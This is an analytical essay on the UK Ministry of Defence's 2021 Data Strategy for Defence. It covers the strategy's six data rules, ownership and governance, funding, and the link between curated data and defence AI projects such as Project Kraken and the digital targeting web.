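# The UK Ministry of Defence's Data Strategy for Defence and data as a strategic asset

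## What is the Data Strategy for Defence, and what does it mean by a strategic asset?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Data strategy for Defence*, published on 27 September 2021, is a policy paper on how the ministry (MOD) and the armed forces should look after and use their data. It sets aims for the MOD to reach by 2025. Data here means records, facts and numbers of every kind, from an aircraft's navigation log to a sailor's training certificates. The MOD wanted its staff to treat all of it as a "strategic asset", second in importance only to people.

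The MOD is both a government department and a military headquarters. It divides its work among Top-Level Budgets (TLBs), which are large parts of the organisation with their own budgets, such as the Army and the Royal Navy. When the strategy came out, Defence Digital, an organisation of around 3,000 staff, was responsible for shared IT. It was part of Strategic Command, which ran capabilities that all the services use. The chief information officer led Defence Digital and was responsible for technology and data across the department, but controlled only part of the money. In *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, put the MOD's digital spending in 2021-22 at about £4.4 billion. Defence Digital had £2.7 billion and the TLBs the rest. The MOD ran more than 2,000 applications and systems, for everything from veterans'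 pensions to communications satellites.

### The Digital Strategy above it

The data strategy is part of a larger plan, the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence*, published four months earlier, on 27 May 2021. In it, the MOD promised three things by 2025. The first was the Digital Backbone, a mix of people, processes, data and technology that would let the MOD share data securely across all its parts. It would connect sensors to decision-makers, and decision-makers to "effectors", the military term for whatever then acts. In one example from the data strategy, a soldier's radio battery sends an alert when it is running low, the logistics team sees the alert at once, and a drone delivers a replacement. The second was the Digital Foundry, a group of software, data and AI teams, including a new Defence AI Centre, that would build tools on the Backbone. The third was a single digital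 function, in which the digital staff of every TLB would work to one plan and common standards. The MOD expected to invest an extra £1.6 billion in this work over ten years.

The Data Strategy for Defence is one of a set of sub-strategies under the Digital Strategy, which the MOD called their "capstone". It covers only one part of the Backbone, data, but the other parts depend heavily on it because a fast network carries bad data as easily as good data.

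### What the MOD thought was wrong

In his foreword to the data strategy, Laurence Lee, then the MOD's second permanent secretary (one of its most senior civil servants), called the department "a data laggard". The MOD was collecting more and more data from its sensors but finding it harder to use. Lee gave the examples of a pilot who had to use an Excel spreadsheet to work out where to drop high-altitude parachutists, and an intelligence analyst who scrolled by hand through 500 gigabytes of captured enemy material, also in a spreadsheet.

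The Ministry of Defence (MOD) attributed its problems with data to several causes. Each part of the department kept data in its own systems, and overlapping copies accumulated. Suppliers held much of the data under contracts that made it hard for the MOD to access it, or to update it without paying. Nobody was clearly responsible for data, and few people had the skills to work with it. Analysts spent their time finding and preparing data before they could analyse it.

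To support its diagnosis, the *Data Strategy for Defence* cites a review of 100 defence systems, in which just 25% had data that was "automatically discoverable", meaning that a user could find it with minimal manual work. The figure comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Data Management Strategy* (2020), published at least eighteen months earlier, which gives it as "less than 25%" and also reports that 33% of the systems did not follow international standards for information. The MOD did not explain how the reviewers picked the 100 systems, which were a small share of all its systems, so the figure is better read as a sign of serious trouble than as a measurement of everything the MOD owned. It also measures only whether data can be found, not whether it is correct.

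The National Audit Office used the example of ordering a pair of boots. Ordering basic goods of this kind for the land forces involved 29 information systems and 23 people, even on a simplified map of the process. One inventory system checks for local stock and forwards the order. Another, at the base, checks the demand and the stock and creates instructions to issue the goods. Other software validates the order, cleans up the address, matches the order to a contract and passes instructions to the warehouses that Leidos, a private supplier, manages for the MOD. Several of the systems only re-route data between the others and convert it into a format that the next one can read. Two of the MOD's three main inventory systems had been in place since the 1980s. The order encounters both kinds of silo because it has to pass between old internal systems and then into a contractor's.

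### An old idea

The MOD had made many of these points before the 2021 strategy. According to the National Audit Office, its Defence Information Vision of 2009 identified inefficient processes and data that was insecure or hard to share. The MOD Information Strategy 2011, which the auditors date to October 2009 despite its title, described information as a strategic asset. In a leaflet introducing that strategy to staff, *MOD Information Strategy 2011* (2011), the MOD used the phrase "collective asset" and told readers that they had a part to play even if they had no specialised information role.

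The Data Management Strategy of 2020 was more detailed. In it the Ministry of Defence set seven objectives:

- make data easier to find and reach
- make people at every level responsible for its upkeep
- improve its quality
- get the whole department using the same data for decisions
- keep it secure
- teach staff to manage it as a strategic asset
- make new data-driven technologies usable

Eight principles accompanied them, including that all defence data has an owner and that someone manages it from creation to disposal. Defence Digital's blog post *Baseball and Defence* (March 2020) compared the change to a baseball team that stopped trusting its scouts' impressions and began buying players based on their statistics.

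The 2021 strategy mostly added a ranking of data as second only to people, a 2025 deadline for its aims, and a stronger threat that programmes breaking the MOD's six new data rules might not win approval. In 2020 the threat had been loss of access to defence data. The National Audit Office pointed out that 11 central government digital strategies over 25 years had failed to change a pattern of poor performance, which gave reason to doubt that another strategy would succeed. But it thought the MOD's latest effort had better prospects than its predecessors because the department's four most senior officials had made digital transformation one of their top priorities.

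### The vision and the four outcomes

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants data to be "an enduring strategic asset, effectively exploited", giving an advantage in battle and making the department more efficient. By "exploitation", the MOD means using data to gain insight, automate processes, control autonomous platforms or adjust plans. "Curated" data is data that someone has organised, checked and described so that others can find it and rely on it. The strategy supports this vision with four outcomes for 2025, each with a test.

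| Outcome for 2025 | The MOD's test for reaching it |
|---|---|
| Data is curated, integrated and ready for people and machines to use | The battlespace is digitalised, and curated data supports work across defence |
| Data ranks as the second most important asset, behind only people | Defence organisations have well-organised data functions and are better at funding, managing and maintaining data |
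| Staff are skilled and use data to gain an advantage | The right sensors, effectors and decision-makers connect at the right time and place |
| The MOD is a data leader with partners, allies and industry | The MOD leads strategic data partnerships and becomes the centre of data expertise with its allies |

These tests are loose. "Better at funding" has no starting point, and the test for skilled staff does not measure skill, since an army could connect all its sensors and still have officers who misread the output. The MOD listed more precise measures later in the paper, such as a 60% increase in qualified data specialists, a rise of at least two levels on the government's five-level scale of data maturity, and a data catalogue (a searchable inventory) in use across all defence organisations. It labelled these as examples, still "to be fully defined". It also admitted that it did not yet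 understand its own benchmarks for data maturity, so readers could not tell what number the 60% increase would start from.

### What makes data a strategic asset

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) attached fairly concrete duties to the phrase "strategic asset" rather than defining it in a sentence. The MOD must know what data it has, where it is and how people use it, even when a supplier holds it. Each area of data needs an owner who protects it and decides who may see, edit and use it. The MOD must also pay to maintain data for as long as the data is useful, as it does for people and weapons.

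The comparison with weapons explains the word "asset". A navy keeps a list of its ships, puts an officer in charge of each one and budgets for repairs until the ship is scrapped. Data tends to get none of this, because it is produced as a by-product. Suppose the Army buys a vehicle whose computers log every fault. Once the purchasing programme closes, nobody is responsible for keeping the logs in order and no budget covers the work. The MOD warned that without upkeep, data "risks becoming a liability". The strategy therefore required the official in charge of each programme to show how its data would outlast the programme, and to write requirements for the data separately from those for the vehicle or aircraft.

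Calling the asset "strategic" also means that it matters to the whole department as well as to the unit that collected it. Fuel records that help a squadron plan its flying also help the Royal Air Force count its carbon emissions. So the MOD asked its people to move from "need to know" to "need to share", which is a difficult change for an organisation that handles secrets.

The strategy's best evidence that shared data is useful was Project Kraken, a platform that the Royal Navy built with industry to link its data on people, engineering and supplies. Kraken cut the time workforce planners needed to test their assumptions from around ten weeks to about two and a half hours, and the time needed to forecast the cost of stores contracts from six weeks to 20 minutes. These are the MOD's own figures for a project it was promoting, but the time saved would be large even if they were heavily overstated.

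### Where the phrase runs out

Kraken's hours are as close as the strategy comes to putting a value on data, and it contains no method for doing so. The hours show what some data turned out to be worth for some tasks, which is little help to an official who has to decide in advance which of two neglected datasets to clean up. The strategy should have included some method, even though it was reasonable to leave out a price in pounds. Any price would be partly invented, because the value of data depends on what people do with it and, unlike a tank, data does not wear out with use. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) had made a start in 2020, when it separated "core" data, which supports critical work and moves between organisations, from data that stays where it was made, and gave priority to the core. The 2021 strategy refers back to this division, which helps officials rank datasets against each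 other but not against anything else the MOD might buy.

The Data Strategy for Defence describes data as "second only to people". Read literally, this ranks data above ships, aircraft and ammunition, though the Ministry of Defence (MOD) probably did not mean that it would set its budget that way. Elsewhere in the paper, the MOD wrote that it would treat data "in the same manner" as people, weapons and equipment, which makes data their equal. A commander could not use either statement to decide whether to cut spare parts or the team that keeps the maintenance records straight. The phrase is more useful as a statement of attitude. The National Audit Office had found that government often does not see data as a priority, and it counted the MOD's intention to recognise data as a strategic asset as good practice.

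### Who pays

The Ministry of Defence argued that data needs "dedicated, consistent and enduring" funding, and it divided the cost between the Defence Data Office, TLBs and programmes. The Defence Data Office, the unit in Defence Digital that sets and checks data standards, gets an annual budget from the Digital Backbone funding to develop the common framework, govern data spending and check that others comply. TLBs must use their own budgets to fund a local data leader and team, training, and local projects such as catalogues. Programmes must budget for the data side of whatever they deliver, including curation, and for expert advice on meeting the standards.

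The strategy does not quantify any of these shares or ring-fence funding for TLBs or programmes. The MOD was poorly placed to do either because it did not have a clear view of who was spending what on data. One of the Data Office's first jobs was to establish this.

Under this arrangement, a TLB pays the whole cost of cleaning up and describing its data, while much of the benefit goes to other parts of defence. A TLB that is short of money therefore has good reason to put the work off, and better accounting would not change that. The threat to withhold approval gives the MOD some influence over new programmes, but much less over the thousands of legacy systems already in service.

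Money was short from the start. The National Audit Office found that the MOD had planned to spend £658 million on digital transformation in the first four years but had only £410 million available, and that the Digital Foundry needed another £260 million. Senior leaders did not want to delay anything. By March 2022 Defence Digital had balanced its ten-year budget by lowering its cost forecasts by £190 million, promising £160 million more in efficiencies, moving £110 million of day-to-day spending into capital and stopping £60 million of lower-priority work. The Foundry received the money it needed. Officials made these choices in the ordinary annual budget round, and the data strategy had no rule to guide them. The need for more data skills emerged as critical only after the round had closed.

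## What do the six data rules require, and who answers for the data?

The strategy gives its practical instructions as six data rules. Data must be sovereign, standardised, exploitable, secure, curated and enduring, and every programme in the MOD has to show that it complies. The rules overlap a good deal. For instance, a database known only within one headquarters breaks at least three of them.

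### Sovereign

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) uses "sovereign" to mean that it knows and controls its own data, setting the policy and checking that people follow it, "regardless of who has custody". The word is a little misleading, because in most discussions of technology, sovereign data is data that stays in the country, beyond the reach of foreign companies and courts. An American company could hold British military data under this rule if the contract gave the MOD enough control, but a British company that charged the MOD every time it wanted its own maintenance records would break it. The rule therefore leaves open how far the MOD should rely on foreign suppliers, a question that its contract with the US software company Palantir later raised.

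The MOD has this rule because it could not list what thousands of its legacy systems held, and because some contracts locked its data in. Officials must now write data requirements into contracts and think before sharing data in ways that weaken the MOD's control. Responsibility for data "cannot and will no longer be outsourced". Contracts already in force are harder to fix, because a supplier with no duty to hand over data can charge what it likes for it. The strategy calls for "assertive management" of suppliers.

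### Standardised and curated

In its 2020 data management strategy, the Ministry of Defence admitted that it could not count its own people accurately because its many systems did not apply the same standards. DataIQ's *How the Ministry of Defence found its data guardians* reports that in 2014 the ministry's estates body also did not know how many buildings it had. People thought the number was 150,000. Tony Gosling, who led the work, first had to define a building, because two lists can only be added together if both use the same definition.

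Under the standardised rule, staff must identify the master version of each set of facts and reuse it before creating another. They must also adopt standards that others already use, including those of NATO, industry and the UK government's Data Standards Authority. The MOD also wants to develop standards with the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Under the 2020 strategy, anyone departing from a suitable NATO or government standard needed a strong justification, endorsed by the chief information officer or chief data officer. The NATO Stock Number illustrates the benefit of shared standards. Allies use common definitions for the items in their supply chains, so a British storekeeper and a foreign one can tell they are talking about the same part.

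The aim is interoperability, which requires more than connecting systems. If one system sends an aircraft's height in feet and another reads it in metres, the network has delivered the data correctly, but the second system places the aircraft at the wrong height. Systems must interpret the data's content, context and meaning in the same way.

The MOD planned two common architectures to help programmes comply with the rules. The Information Reference Architecture contains standards and design patterns for programmes to follow. The Common Technology Architecture describes shared services, such as storage and networks, that projects can use to build systems that connect to the Digital Backbone. Programmes must also use application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one piece of software to request data from another. The MOD had chosen an open API standard in 2020, partly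 because it separates data from the system that holds it, and partly for security, since staff can monitor requests to each service and notice an abnormal number of them.

The curated rule requires data to be checked, described and separate from the "platform" that produced it, meaning the ship, aircraft, vehicle or IT system. If only the manufacturer's software can open an aircraft's logs, the MOD has to keep that software working for as long as it wants the logs. Separation does create work, because the description has to be kept with the data. A temperature reading is of little use to an engineer who no longer knows which sensor took it or when that sensor was last calibrated.

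The data catalogue holds those descriptions, known as metadata. The MOD also planned a Data Estate Map, which sounds like much the same thing. Users would search it for data and see the data's quality, origin, security classification, rules of use and owner's name. By April 2022 the Defence Data Office had built an early version with the Navy and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement body, according to Bhamu (2022), in *Strategy to Execution Series*.

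The MOD warned staff not to insist on perfect standards and catalogues if this would delay delivery. That is sensible advice for an organisation that might otherwise spend years refining them, but managers of late programmes could also use it as an excuse to neglect them.

### Exploitable and secure

The exploitable rule is meant to get data to the people who will use it, ideally through self-service tools so they don't have to ask a specialist. Different parts of the MOD often wanted the same insight but could not combine their data or their analysts, so they did the work twice and came up with different answers. Staff must now make data available to machines wherever it is stored, agree sharing terms with suppliers, and treat data as something they "need to share".

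The secure rule, "Secure and Digital by Design", applies to data from creation to disposal. Staff must know the classification of their data, obey data protection law and follow ethical principles. They also need the means to detect when an intruder has compromised data and to work out how it may have changed, because an enemy who secretly alters a set of coordinates may do more harm than one who copies them. Access controls must give the right people the right data "and no more".

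"Need to share" and "no more" are hard to obey at once. They are compatible in principle because everyone can see in the catalogue that a dataset exists, but only those with a reason and the right clearance can open it. The main change is then that the owner has to justify refusing a request, whereas under "need to know" an analyst has to justify making one.

In practice owners have a reason to share too little data, since sharing too much may lead to an inquiry and withholding it will at worst annoy a colleague. The MOD's Afghan data breaches are likely to reinforce this caution. The decision is harder when data could be combined. A list of fuel deliveries and a list of leave dates may each be harmless, but together they could show when a unit is about to deploy, and neither owner would see this from one list alone. Yet much of what the MOD wants to do involves combining data. In 2020 it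 said that combining data of different classifications, from top secret to public, was essential to intelligence and military operations, and that its security manual needed revising to allow for this. The 2021 rules include no guidance on how to weigh the risk of a combination against its value.

### Enduring

Data must outlive the project that created it. Programmes have to plan for this, and the MOD told them to include the growth, maintenance and archiving of data in their technical requirements. It also told its organisations not to delegate ownership. Keeping everything, as the rule's name suggests, would be expensive and, for some personal data, unlawful. The secure rule covers disposal, so somebody has to decide when data is no longer useful.

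### Owners, stewards and core data

The data owner answers for one area of data, such as personnel records, and controls access to it. A data steward keeps the data and its metadata accurate and fit for use. In 2020 the MOD said that owners should come from the business users of the data, not from the IT staff who look after the systems. A database administrator can tell whether a personnel file is corrupted, but can't judge whether a sailor's diving certificate should count as current or who should know about it.

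Elsewhere, the strategy is less clear about who is responsible for data. It describes data as "everyone's responsibility" and all personnel as accountable for it, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that nobody was accountable. It also has no procedure for an analyst to follow when an owner refuses a request. The rules refer officials to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Data Management Strategy* (2020) for how owners and stewards should work, but the ministry has since withdrawn that document and refers readers to the 2021 strategy.

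Owners and stewards were to concentrate on core data, which moves between organisations inside or outside the MOD, such as data on people, costs, locations and equipment. Non-core data, such as system administration records, stays where it was created. Organisations should treat both with care, and can manage non-core data as strictly as core data if it matters enough to them.

This division is flawed because it depends on what people already share. Fault logs that never leave an Army workshop count as non-core, so they get lower priority for cataloguing, even if the Navy runs the same engine and would find them very useful. The MOD would have done better to sort data by who could use it.

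### The hub and the spokes

The MOD calls its arrangement "hub and spoke". The hub is the Defence Data Office, led by the chief data officer with authority from the chief information officer. The office sets and checks standards, provides specialist advice, and gets data onto the agendas of the MOD's decision-making bodies. The spokes are the TLBs and other defence organisations, which do most of the work on the data and must produce evidence that they follow the rules. The hub could let the more capable spokes run some of the checks themselves, under its oversight.

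DE&S is one spoke with its own senior data leader. Its *Chief Data Officer Candidate Pack* (2024) described DE&S as one of the MOD's recognised leaders in data maturity and said it now had to extend this to the battlefield, where platforms must exchange data ever faster, including with allies. A recruitment brochure is weak evidence of how good DE&S's data was, but it shows that the organisation thought the job warranted a senior civil servant.

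The hub needed outside help to set itself up. A notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2022), records a £744,163 contract with the consultancy KPMG from December 2021 to March 2022, for work that included delivering a "Data Governance chain of command". The contract suggests that the MOD lacked the people to build one quickly. It does not break the ban on outsourcing responsibility, since consultants can design a chain of command without being part of it.

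### The boards and the threat

Three boards were to govern data. The MOD ranks its boards by stars, as it does senior officers. One star corresponds to a brigadier, two to a major general and three to a lieutenant general, or to civil servants of similar rank.

| Board | Level | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Data Committee | Three-star | The overall direction for data, and the outcomes and requirements that matter most across defence |
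| Strategic Data Steering Group | Two-star | The data priorities and roadmap, which major programmes get effort and resources, and whether local data strategies fit the main one |
| Data Management Board | One-star | Who the data owners and stewards are, how organisations adopt common practices, and which working groups to set up |

The strategy does not give any of the three the power to stop a programme. Bodies with wider responsibilities hold that power. The Investment Approvals Committee considers major spending proposals, and the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee challenges the case for new military capabilities. The MOD had added data to both committees' terms of reference. Programmes were to apply a Data Controls Framework, a tool for making sure that each project provides for managing its data.

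The Ministry of Defence said non-compliance "could be a blocker" to approval. It expected exceptions but did not say who could grant them, or how serious a failure would have to be to block approval. If a committee were considering a late and badly needed armoured vehicle, and the Data Office noted that the vehicle's logs were in a proprietary format, the committee would probably approve the vehicle and ask for a plan to fix the logs. The threat works best early on, when a programme team would rather add a clause than risk an argument later, so its effect depends on whether the Data Office sees the requirements before the team has settled them.

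### An illustration: buying a surveillance drone

The following purchase is invented, to show how the rules would work together.

If the Army sets up a programme to buy a surveillance drone, the official in charge includes data in the key user requirements, the short list of things the drone must do to be worth having. As well as meeting requirements for range and endurance, the drone must supply video, position logs and fault reports in formats that NATO allies can read, with a time and place attached to every video frame. The official also has to explain who outside the programme might use the footage, and why.

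The lawyers then write the contract. One clause gives the MOD all the data through a documented interface at no extra charge, including the fault reports, which the manufacturer would prefer not to share. Another forbids the manufacturer to reuse the footage without permission. The programme team submits the clauses to the Investment Approvals Committee along with the price. Adding a missing clause costs less at this stage because several companies are still competing for the contract.

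Once the drone is flying, an intelligence colonel becomes the owner of its imagery. Her steward, a civilian analyst, notices that one batch of drones is recording height in feet instead of metres, corrects the affected records and gets the ground crew to change the setting. The footage is core data because the Navy and allies will use it, while the squadron's battery-charging rota is non-core.

The catalogue entry lists the region and dates the footage covers, its quality, its classification and the colonel's name, but does not contain the footage. A Navy analyst studying smuggling routes finds the entry and asks for access. The colonel lets him view the coastal footage for three months, after which the system removes his access. An engineer gets the fault reports without the pictures, and an ally gets a copy that leaves out the launch site. But if the colonel is busy or cautious, the analyst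 may wait a long time, because the strategy sets no deadline for her reply.

Fifteen years later the Army scraps the drone. The programme team broke up long ago, but if someone remembered to appoint a successor to the colonel, that successor still owns the imagery, and analysts can open it without the manufacturer's software. The successor deletes footage of identifiable people that the MOD has no lawful reason to keep, and saves a series that shows how a harbour grew.

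### Who is in charge in 2026

The people at the top and the organisation around them have changed since 2021. Defence Digital used to be part of Strategic Command. techUK's *2025 the year in defence* (2025), a review by the technology trade association, describes how Defence Reform, a reorganisation in operation from April 2025, moved it into the new National Armaments Director Group, which buys and supports the forces' equipment.

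Charles Forte, who ran digital when the strategy came out, retired in June 2026 after eight years, and Claire Fry stood in. In August the MOD named Dan Rodenhurst as Forte's permanent successor, with the title of chief digital and information officer. According to the MOD's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, he would start in September as a director general in the NAD Group, lead more than 3,000 specialists and sit on the Defence Executive Committee. Markson (2026), in *New MoD chief digital and information officer named*, reported that he came from a government post running defence and security IT, and had earlier led engineering organisations at Shell, Tate & Lyle and Accenture.

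The move should help with the sovereign and curated rules because it puts the head of data in the same group as the people who negotiate equipment contracts. But it may make other things harder, because the armed forces, which produce and use much of the data, are now in a separate part of the MOD under the Chief of the Defence Staff. Rodenhurst has to persuade them from outside.

The chief data officer's job survives in a merged form. In March 2026 the MOD advertised for a chief artificial intelligence and data officer at £185,000 a year plus a bonus (Ministry of Defence, *Chief Artificial Intelligence & Data Officer*, 2026). The role combines leadership of AI with leadership of data and information, and adds responsibility for working with non-operational parts of the department on their digital needs. The holder still oversees data standards and is to deliver on "data as a strategic asset".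 The MOD does not appear to have announced who got the job. The data office was still operating in January, when a Contracts Finder (2026) notice described the "Defence CDO Office" as responsible for the technical parts of the data strategy. The merger puts a more powerful official in charge of data, but one who has many other duties and whom ministers are more likely to ask about AI than about metadata.

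What happened to the three data boards is less clear. The structure was already shifting by April 2022, when Bhamu, then a division head in the Data Office, was chairing a Delivery Group on Data with members from over 20 organisations. The group's work of agreeing priorities and common frameworks looks a lot like that of the one-star and two-star boards. The Ministry of Defence's *Our governance* lists the department's top committees, including ones for safety and people but none for data. But the data boards could still exist, since they sat below the top level even in 2021. The Ministry of Defence's *Accounting Officer System Statement* (2026) describes 13 "functions" that cut across the department, with boards to coordinate them, and a board of this kind may well have replaced the data boards. The Investment Approvals Committee still exists, so the MOD still has a body that could block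 a programme over its data.

Ministers and senior officers used different terms in their open letter of June 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). It calls for "a Defence-wide network of data product owners" and a "federated data mesh", in which each part of an organisation runs its own data as a product for the others to use. A data product owner usually has to satisfy users as well as protect the data, which would correct the older role's bias towards caution. The letter does not explain whether data product owners will replace the data owners of 2021 or are the same people with a new title.

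## How is better data supposed to make AI possible in defence?

Developers use data to train and test an AI model, and the model needs fresh data to work on once it is in service. In an annex to the data strategy, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) called accurate, reliable and interoperable data a "key enabler" of the Digital Foundry. On the strategy's web page, the MOD went further and wrote that the success of the Foundry and the Defence AI Centre depends on data.

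Better data almost certainly makes for better AI. It is less clear whether the MOD has to repair its data before it can use AI much at all, and the answer affects what it should pay for first.

### From an unknown threat to a new tool

The MOD illustrated its claim with a six-step example, adding a line about data, technology or skills to each step. It did not specify the threat in the example, so suppose it is a drone whose radio signal nobody recognises.

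1. Sensors in the field detect the threat, and the soldiers' software cannot classify it. The MOD wants staff to take in, catalogue and enrich the new data. They need the raw recording of the signal, marked with its time, place and sensor, before somebody deletes it.
2. The soldiers report the problem to the Foundry, which tries out emerging technologies. It needs the old software's output as well as the signal, so that it can tell a gap in the software from a faulty sensor.
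3. A Foundry team finds a solution with help from other experts. The MOD's line here is about developing data scientists, but the scientists also need earlier recordings for comparison, and those may belong to the Navy, an ally or a manufacturer.
4. The team develops and tests a tool, and makes the algorithm available for others to reuse. This takes labelled data, meaning recordings that an expert has marked as this drone, another drone or background noise. The team has to hold some back for the test, because a model can do well on recordings it has already seen and still fail on new ones.
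5. The Foundry sends the software out over the Digital Backbone. Sensors in the field must now supply data in a format the tool can read.
6. The soldiers use the tool, and the MOD shares the data across the armed forces and with allies. The Foundry needs a record of the tool's mistakes, or it may not notice when the enemy changes the signal.

The MOD's version makes a good argument for curating data early. The MOD wanted the Foundry to deliver solutions in "near real time", and a team with a few days to build a classifier can't spend months working out who owns the old recordings and what they contain. Somebody has to do that work beforehand, without knowing which threat will appear. However, the MOD's version does not mention labels, test data or mistakes, and it is not based on a real tool.

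### What Kraken shows

The strategy's main evidence is Project Kraken, the Royal Navy platform that cut the time needed for workforce planning tests from weeks to hours and for forecasts of stores costs from weeks to minutes. Most of that time probably went on getting data out of separate systems, cleaning it and reconciling it, since the arithmetic of staff numbers does not take weeks. Kraken automated this work, so the figures are good evidence that joining up data saves analysts' time.

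These savings figures are weak evidence that better data makes AI possible. The MOD described the planners' model as "simple", and although Kraken gave skilled users access to machine learning tools, the MOD did not credit those tools with any of the savings. Testing the claim would require running the same AI system on the data before and after the clean-up, and the MOD reported no such comparison. Personnel and stores records are also fairly easy to work with because each field has a fixed meaning, whereas drone video still needs labelling even when the MOD's databases are well joined up. The figures also measure speed, not forecast accuracy.

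One Kraken result comes closer to what people hope for from AI. The MOD reviewed 20 years of maintenance policy and equipment performance and concluded that it could have avoided 20% of its basic maintenance, which would have saved 97 years of staff effort over ten years. This estimate was made in hindsight, and the Navy had not yet saved anything.

Kraken's buyers and users did not present it as AI either. The Royal Navy's tender, *Project Kraken*, was for an "Enterprise Wide Data Integration Partner". When DE&S, the MOD's procurement body, extended Kraken to its ships teams in May 2023, its *New Ships insights and efficiencies to be delivered by Project Kraken* described Kraken as a data integration tool.

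### Which comes first

The MOD warned against insisting on perfect data foundations, which suggests that it did not expect to finish the data work before starting on AI. It told staff to use whatever standards and catalogues were available when they needed them. Its delivery plan included curated data for just three lines of business and a minimal version of a common data platform for the Foundry to start using. A team following this advice would choose a problem, clean up the data for it and leave the result for others to reuse.

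That works well for predictable tasks such as maintenance, but not for the unknown drone, because it is too late to start preparing the data once the problem appears. The MOD would do best to curate sensor recordings in advance and leave much of its office data until someone has a use for it.

The Army tried AI before the data strategy came out. In May 2021, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade in Estonia tested a machine learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the engine was much faster than the human team and its plans were as good or better. The MOD did not publish the figures, but the trial shows that a useful tool can run on a limited set of data while the rest of the department's data is still disorganised.

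### Data in the 2022 AI strategy

The MOD published its AI strategy in June 2022, nearly nine months after the data strategy. It repeated that data was second only to people, and gave its leaders five sets of questions to check whether they were ready for AI. One set covered whether they had accessible, structured data. The others covered where AI was the right solution, whether staff had the culture and skills to act on its results, whether they had enough computing power, and whether they could build and update models quickly. Data had become one requirement among several, which is more realistic than treating it as the foundation for everything else.

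The MOD admitted that its data was "too often stove-piped, badly curated, undervalued and even discarded". It also counted over 200 AI-related research and development programmes under way. Poor data had evidently not stopped the research, but it could still prevent a successful experiment from spreading beyond the unit that ran it.

Besides tidying up existing records, the AI strategy promised that the MOD would require software products to record how people used them and how well they performed, so that ordinary work would generate data for AI. The MOD would also check datasets for bias and protect them from adversaries who might "poison" them by planting false examples to make a model learn the wrong thing. It would make it easier to declassify data for fast-moving AI developers.

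The MOD also promised cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022, and for more highly classified data by 2024. Without this, developers may have good data but nowhere to train a large model on it. The MOD missed the 2022 deadline. A senior official told MPs that an on-premises Secret cloud had been running since early 2023, but he did not explain how it would help AI developers.

### What MPs heard

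That exchange appears in *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, which the cross-party House of Commons Defence Committee published in January 2025. The committee concluded that the MOD had diagnosed its data problem correctly in 2021 and had the right ambitions, but that many of the problems persisted. It asked the MOD to report by July 2025 on whether it had achieved the data strategy's four outcomes.

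The company Scale AI told the inquiry that much of the data defence routinely collects is not "AI-ready". Contractors and allies hold a lot more data, which the MOD cannot always identify or share. Labelling data is slow and expensive because labellers need security clearance. Faculty, a British AI company, suggested using reservists to label data at the Official Sensitive level, which is well below Secret.

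Faculty's other complaints were about access to data. Clearance for its staff had recently become quicker, but small companies still struggled to get their IT systems certified, which Faculty called "a key blocker" even for moderately sensitive data. Better curation would not solve this problem. The committee recommended faster clearances and synthetic datasets, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones. Simon Harwood of the defence company Leonardo cautioned that synthetic datasets are useful only if they are good enough.

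These witnesses had a commercial interest, since Scale AI's business includes preparing data for AI and Faculty wanted contracts that depended on access. The committee's section on data does not name an AI project that failed because its data was poor. But the companies' account matches what the MOD wrote about itself in 2021 and 2022, when it had no reason to exaggerate its failings.

### The digital targeting web

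The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 made data part of a plan for a common digital foundation, on which the forces would run AI and autonomous systems. The foundation's most ambitious use would be the digital targeting web, a network linking sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services. If a Navy drone spots a missile launcher, a commander should be able to see it at once and choose between an Army rocket, a jet and a cyber attack. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, records that the government accepted the review's recommendation to deliver the web in 2027, with a "minimum viable product", or basic working version, in 2026. The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* put the investment at more than £1 billion.

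The web is a harder test of the data strategy than Kraken because its systems have to exchange usable data within seconds. A workforce planner who sees an odd number can ring a colleague about it, but if the drone and the rocket launcher use different map references, somebody has to notice before the rocket is fired. The web also needs more than compatible data. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper by Noah Sylvia for the defence think tank RUSI, endorses the concept but argues that success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

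The defence minister Luke Pollard acknowledged in *Armed Forces* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that the basic capabilities of the common platform already existed and staff were using them, but not at the scale or speed the review required. He cited new agreements with Palantir and Google as progress.

### Where the money goes

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan*, published on 30 June 2026, allocated larger sums to the idea for the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30.

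| Item | Planned spending |
|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | £5.5 billion |
| Digital targeting web | £1.8 billion |
| Taskforce RAID, which develops AI for front-line use | £100 million |
| Project Frontier, for AI that supports decisions, and related work | £100 million |
| AI to help land commanders make decisions | £80 million |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |

The four AI items come to £300 million, so the Backbone gets about 18 times as much. The £300 million leaves out the AI that the MOD funds inside the targeting web and other programmes. *Military Intelligence* (2026), a written answer the MOD gave in July, lists the Backbone's contents as cloud platforms, networks, data centres, applications and cyber defence, so the money is not mainly for data in the sense of the 2021 strategy. The answer gives no separate figure for cataloguing or curating data. The MOD could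 therefore spend the whole £5.5 billion and have much better networks, but still have badly described data.

Under the plan, Taskforce RAID is to produce results in sprints of six to nine months, using AI to speed up planning, control swarms of drones, combine intelligence and make sense of radio and radar signals. In parallel, the MOD will invest in the digital and data infrastructure that it argues it needs to go beyond such projects and use AI "at scale". This claim is narrower and more believable than the one on the data strategy's web page. The MOD now also describes computing power as a critical limiting factor.

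### What the web had delivered by late 2026

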